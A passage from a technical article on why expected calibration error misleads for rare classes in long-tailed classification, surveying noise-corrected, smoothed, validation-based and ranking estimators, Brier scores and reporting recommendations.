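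Suppose a class makes up 0.1% of the test set and a network always gives it a probability of zero. All the images fall into the lowest bin, where the mean probability is 0% and the class's frequency is 0.1%. The calibration error for this class is therefore 0.1%, even though the network never identifies an example of it. A balanced test set doesn't help if there are many classes. Each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-LT makes up 0.1% of its test set, so if a network gave zero probability to all 136 few-shot classes, they would add only about 0.014 percentage points to its class-wise ECE.

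Class-wise ECE also has a low maximum. The error for one class can't exceed its mean predicted probability plus its frequency. Across all classes, the mean probabilities sum to one and so do the frequencies. The errors therefore sum to at most two, and their average over *K* classes is at most 2/*K*. That is 20% for ten classes, 2% for a hundred and 0.2% for a thousand. The class-wise ECE of 5.11% that Chen and Su measured on CIFAR-10-LT would be impossible on CIFAR-100-LT.

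Dividing each class's error by the class's frequency makes the error easier to interpret. A network that never predicts a class then has an error of 100% on that class, however rare it is.

### Do rare birds only seem better calibrated?

For two of the bird-sound networks that Schwinger and colleagues tested, Perch v2 and ConvNeXt, ECE was lower for rarer species. Their low frequency probably explains this. Both networks were underconfident almost everywhere, with overconfidence scores of at most 0.07% on every collection. If a species' probability is too low in every bin, its ECE equals its frequency minus its mean probability, so ECE can't be higher than the frequency. A network that always gave each species half the probability it should would have an ECE of 5% for a bird on 10% of the recordings and 0.05% for one on 0.1%.

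The same effect appears when the researchers combine recordings from different places. Perch v2 had an ECE between 1.4% and 15.9% on each of the seven test collections, but only 0.9% on all of them together. Most birds live in only some of the places, so recordings from the other places add many correct probabilities close to zero, which lower the ECE. Overconfidence on some collections can't have cancelled underconfidence on others, since the network was underconfident on all seven.

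A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each species occurs in only one collection and the networks make no errors about it elsewhere. Each collection's ECE is then multiplied by its share of the total recording time. Weighting the results by the number of annotated calls gives a combined ECE of 1.1% for Perch v2 and 1.2% for ConvNeXt, close to the measured 0.9% and 1.1%.

This explanation doesn't fit the other two networks, AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE. They often gave birds too high a probability, in which case the error can exceed the bird's frequency. Schwinger and colleagues also caution that when a species has only a few recordings, a single recording can noticeably change the species' score.

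### Thousands of labels

The problem is most extreme for classifiers that choose among thousands or millions of labels, for instance to tag documents or recommend products. Ullah and Zhang (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, tested such classifiers on Eurlex, a collection of legal documents with 3,956 possible labels. One classifier, Renee, had a calibration error of 0.05% over all labels but 9.25% over the five highest-scoring labels for each document.

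Renee's error of 0.05% means little, because even a classifier that gave every label a probability of zero would have a small error. A document has 5.3 labels on average, which is 0.13% of all labels, so that classifier's average error would be only 0.13%. Renee's error is more than a third of that. (The formula in the paper adds up the errors of all labels, but a value this small looks like an average.)

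Ullah and Zhang recommend measuring ECE on only the top few labels. This removes the thousands of easy zeros and suits a system that displays five suggestions. But a rare label that never reaches the top five is left out of the measurement, and common labels can still outweigh the rare ones that do. Ullah and Zhang leave the calibration of individual labels to future work.

The top labels need a separate check even if every label is calibrated. In an example by Ullah and Zhang, a classifier gives label 1 a probability of 70% on two equally common documents, where the true probabilities are 80% and 60%, so label 1 is calibrated on average. The classifier gives label 2 its correct probabilities, 90% on the first document and 40% on the second. Label 1 therefore has the highest score only on the second document, where its probability is 10 points too high.

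### Noise in small groups

Now suppose a bin contains *n* predictions, each with a probability *p* of being right, and the classifier gives exactly this probability as its confidence. The measured accuracy will still differ from *p* by chance. It is approximately normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the average absolute value of a centred normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The average gap is therefore

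$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}-p\bigr|\approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a confidence of 80%, this approximation gives 7.1 points for a bin of 20 predictions (the exact value is 7.0) and 0.71 points for one of 2,000. ECE uses absolute gaps, so positive and negative chance errors in different bins add up instead of canceling.

The table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier whose predictions fill ten bins between 50% and 100% equally:

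| Predictions in the group | Average ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9% |
| 300 | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |

If a test set with a natural class mix has 10,000 head predictions and 300 tail predictions, the tail group will usually have a much higher ECE even if both groups are perfectly calibrated. Repeating the experiment and averaging the results won't remove this small-sample bias. A fairer comparison repeatedly draws 300 head predictions at random, computes the ECE of each draw, and compares these values with the tail group's ECE.

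Balanced test sets reduce the problem if images are grouped by true class. ImageNet-LT has 6,800 test images of few-shot classes and 19,550 of many-shot classes, so both groups are large. If images are grouped by predicted class, the tail group can still be small, because a network biased towards common classes may rarely predict tail classes.

The bias matters less when the real error is large. If a bin of 20 predictions is truly overconfident by 40 percentage points, chance will almost never reverse the sign of the gap, and the average measured gap will be close to 40. Small samples can therefore reveal a severe error in a rare class, but they are poor evidence of a mild one.

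Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how many predictions are needed to detect miscalibration. They spread the confidences evenly from 0 to 1 and used a test that wrongly flags 5% of perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. Testing individual classes on CIFAR-100 provides only 100 images per class, far fewer than even 500.

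### Equal-count bins and corrections for noise

Roelofs and colleagues also compared ways of estimating calibration error. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten real image classifiers and used the curves to simulate test sets with a known calibration error. Bins with equal numbers of predictions consistently gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, many of which can be nearly empty.

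Another remedy subtracts the expected noise. Kumar and colleagues analyse an estimator from meteorology that does this for squared gaps:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}\right].$$

Take a bin with a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%, so that the squared gap is 0.01. With 20 predictions, the correction is 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011, and the result is slightly negative. The 10-point gap is about what chance would produce. With 2,000 predictions, the correction is only 0.0001, and nearly the whole gap remains. (A bin with a single prediction has no correction, because the formula would divide by zero.)

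Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of with the number itself. Researchers can therefore use narrower bins, which reduce cancellation. In tests on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were closer to the error on the full evaluation set, especially with many bins or few predictions.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins automatically. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins for which it did. In their simulations, the method's average bias was about a third smaller than the corrected estimator's, although the corrected estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. Their method also picked the best recalibration method for seven of the ten classifiers,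 compared with three for ordinary ECE.

This method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and a change in the class mix can violate that assumption. On the balanced mix, the three patterns have accuracies of 32.2%, 97.6% and 80.0%, from least to most confident. With exact frequencies, the method would stop at two bins, one for patterns B and C together and one for pattern A. The ECE with those bins is again 19.8%.

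Near zero, the choice of bins can decide which model looks best. After Ullah and Zhang recalibrated their classifiers on Eurlex, the errors were:

| Classifier | Equal-width bins | Equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|
| LightXML | 0.26% | 0.74% |
| CascadeXML | 0.43% | 0.47% |
| Renee | 0.59% | 0.65% |

LightXML is the best of the three models with one kind of bin and the worst with the other. Ullah and Zhang conclude that all the recalibrated models are much better than before, but that nobody can reliably rank them.

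### Smoothing instead of bins

Smoothed measures replace bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, so a tiny change in one prediction can't make the result jump. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) does this by adding random noise to the logits before computing the error. It proves that the estimate approaches the smoothed error as the test set size $n$ grows, typically deviating from it by at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the amount of smoothing.

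Smoothing still requires choosing $\sigma$, much like choosing a bin width. Strong smoothing mixes opposite errors, while weak smoothing requires more data. For instance, the logits of patterns B and C differ by only 0.04, so noise much larger than that would mix the two patterns just as a shared bin does. For a group a hundred times smaller, $\sigma$ would have to be a hundred times larger to keep the same bound. Smoothing also doesn't stop common classes from outweighing rare ones.

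### Estimates that err on the low side

V-ECE, a method from Berta and colleagues, avoids the upward bias by fitting a recalibration function to part of the data and testing it on the rest. A function that fits only noise won't improve the predictions on new data. In their two-class tests, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring, as binned ECE does, were too high in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE.

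In small groups of rare-class examples, ordinary ECE tends to overstate miscalibration when the classifier is well calibrated, while V-ECE tends to miss real miscalibration because a few examples aren't enough to learn the correction. A clearly positive V-ECE is therefore good evidence of miscalibration in a tail group, but a value near zero is weak evidence of calibration. The study used test sets of 915 to 10,177 examples, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a few dozen.

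Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, use neither bins nor a fitted function. They sort the predictions by their probabilities, so that $p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_n$, and compute

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-p_i)(y_{i+1}-p_{i+1}),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 otherwise. Two neighbours have almost the same probability. If both are too high by 10 points, each difference averages −0.1 and their product averages 0.01, the squared error. Chance affects the two outcomes independently, so it averages out of the product.

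The estimate's expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and with at least four predictions it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. In the three-pattern example, with ties in random order and a large test set, the square root of the estimate would be about 30%, which matches the square root of the true squared calibration error. Using ten bins would give 20%. In tests with four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, the method's estimates were substantially closer to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews than binned estimates were.

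This finer resolution makes the method noisier. Chatterjee and Barber also derive a test for perfect calibration. For 20 predictions near 80% confidence, it would flag a measured squared error above roughly 0.059, equivalent to a steady gap of 24 points between confidence and accuracy. Comparing the group's accuracy with its mean confidence would flag a gap of 15 points. For 2,000 predictions, the thresholds fall to 7.7 points for the test and 1.5 for the simpler comparison. The simpler comparison is more sensitive when the classifier is overconfident throughout a small tail group.

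Both methods also need head and tail images to be grouped separately. In the example where every prediction has 90% confidence, a tail image's neighbours are mostly head images, so the ranking method would give almost no error on the test set with 950 head images.

### What no estimator can guarantee

No method can reliably estimate the true calibration error of every possible classifier. Chatterjee and Barber state a version of this result for squared error. If a model can output every probability in some interval around *c*, then for any estimator and any number of examples, there is a data distribution for which the average estimate is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$. At *c* = 0.8, that is 0.08, eight times the squared error of a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy (0.01).

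Two imaginary models show why. Both give probabilities very close to 80%, and no two examples get exactly the same one. With the first model, each event has an 80% chance of happening, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated. With the second, the exact probability determines the outcome. For example, the event always happens at 80.0013% and never at 80.0014%, and overall it happens at 80% of these values. The second model's squared calibration error is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A test set never contains the same value twice, so the data from the two models look alike, and any estimate of this error must be wrong by at least about 0.08 for one of them.

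Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like the second model. If the gap between probability and frequency changes gradually, the ranking method's expected value is close to the true error. The difference is at most $(V+1)/n$, where *V* is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as the probability goes from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of predictions. With *V* = 1, this limit is 0.001 for 2,000 predictions but 0.1 for 20, which is the square of a gap of about 32 percentage points. An estimate for a rare class therefore depends much more on the assumption of gradual change than an estimate for a common class does.

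### Brier scores as a second measure

A score is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper. ECE isn't, since a classifier that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input can have an ECE of zero. In the experiments in *JUCAL* (2026), calibrate-then-pool came second on the other measures but was among the worst on ECE, so the choice of measure can change how methods rank.

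A better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration. Ullah and Zhang tested two classifiers on AmazonCat, a collection with 13,330 product categories. AttentionXML had the lower ECE on the top five labels (2.65% versus 4.16%), but LightXML had the better Brier score (10.83% versus 11.36%). Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration error from both, and LightXML still had the better Brier score, so its advantage came from separating the labels better. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing calibration and label separation in one diagram. It found histogram binning and isotonic regression much harder to compare when label separation wasn't shown.

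The average Brier score has the same weakness as ECE for rare classes. A single prediction scores at most 2, so a class that makes up 0.1% of the test set can change the average by at most 0.002. Scoring each true class separately doesn't solve this, because a model can improve its score on the rare class by exaggerating that class's probability, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed.

One can instead compute a two-class Brier score for the rare class over all images and compare it with the score of a constant guess. A network that never gives the class any probability scores 0.001, while always guessing 0.1% scores 0.000999. The network does no better than the constant guess, although its class-wise ECE is only 0.1%.

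### Reporting calibration on long-tailed data

These steps cover the main ways in which a single ECE can mislead:

1. State the class mix of the training and test sets, and say whether the probabilities were meant for the test mix. If users will face a natural mix, include results for it.
2. Divide the predictions into head, medium and tail by predicted class, using thresholds chosen in advance. Report accuracy by true class separately, as a measure of how many rare cases the classifier misses.
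3. For each group, give the number of predictions, the mean confidence, the accuracy and the difference between the last two, with a 95% interval. This difference has no upward bias in small groups because it keeps its sign. For the 96 tail predictions in the table above, it is 69 points, give or take 8.
4. Add an ECE for each group, because opposite errors can cancel in the simple difference. Use equal-count bins, state their number and correct for noise. Schwinger and colleagues also recommend reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately.
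5. Show what chance alone would produce. Lane describes consistency resampling, which draws new labels from assumed probabilities. To test for perfect calibration, count each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. In a bin of 20 predictions at 80%, for instance, an accuracy anywhere from 65% to 95% would be unremarkable.
6. Compare groups of equal size, drawing random subsets of the larger one.
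7. Report a Brier score or cross-entropy next to the score of a constant guess.
8. If a class has too few test examples for a useful interval, say so and report it only as part of a group.
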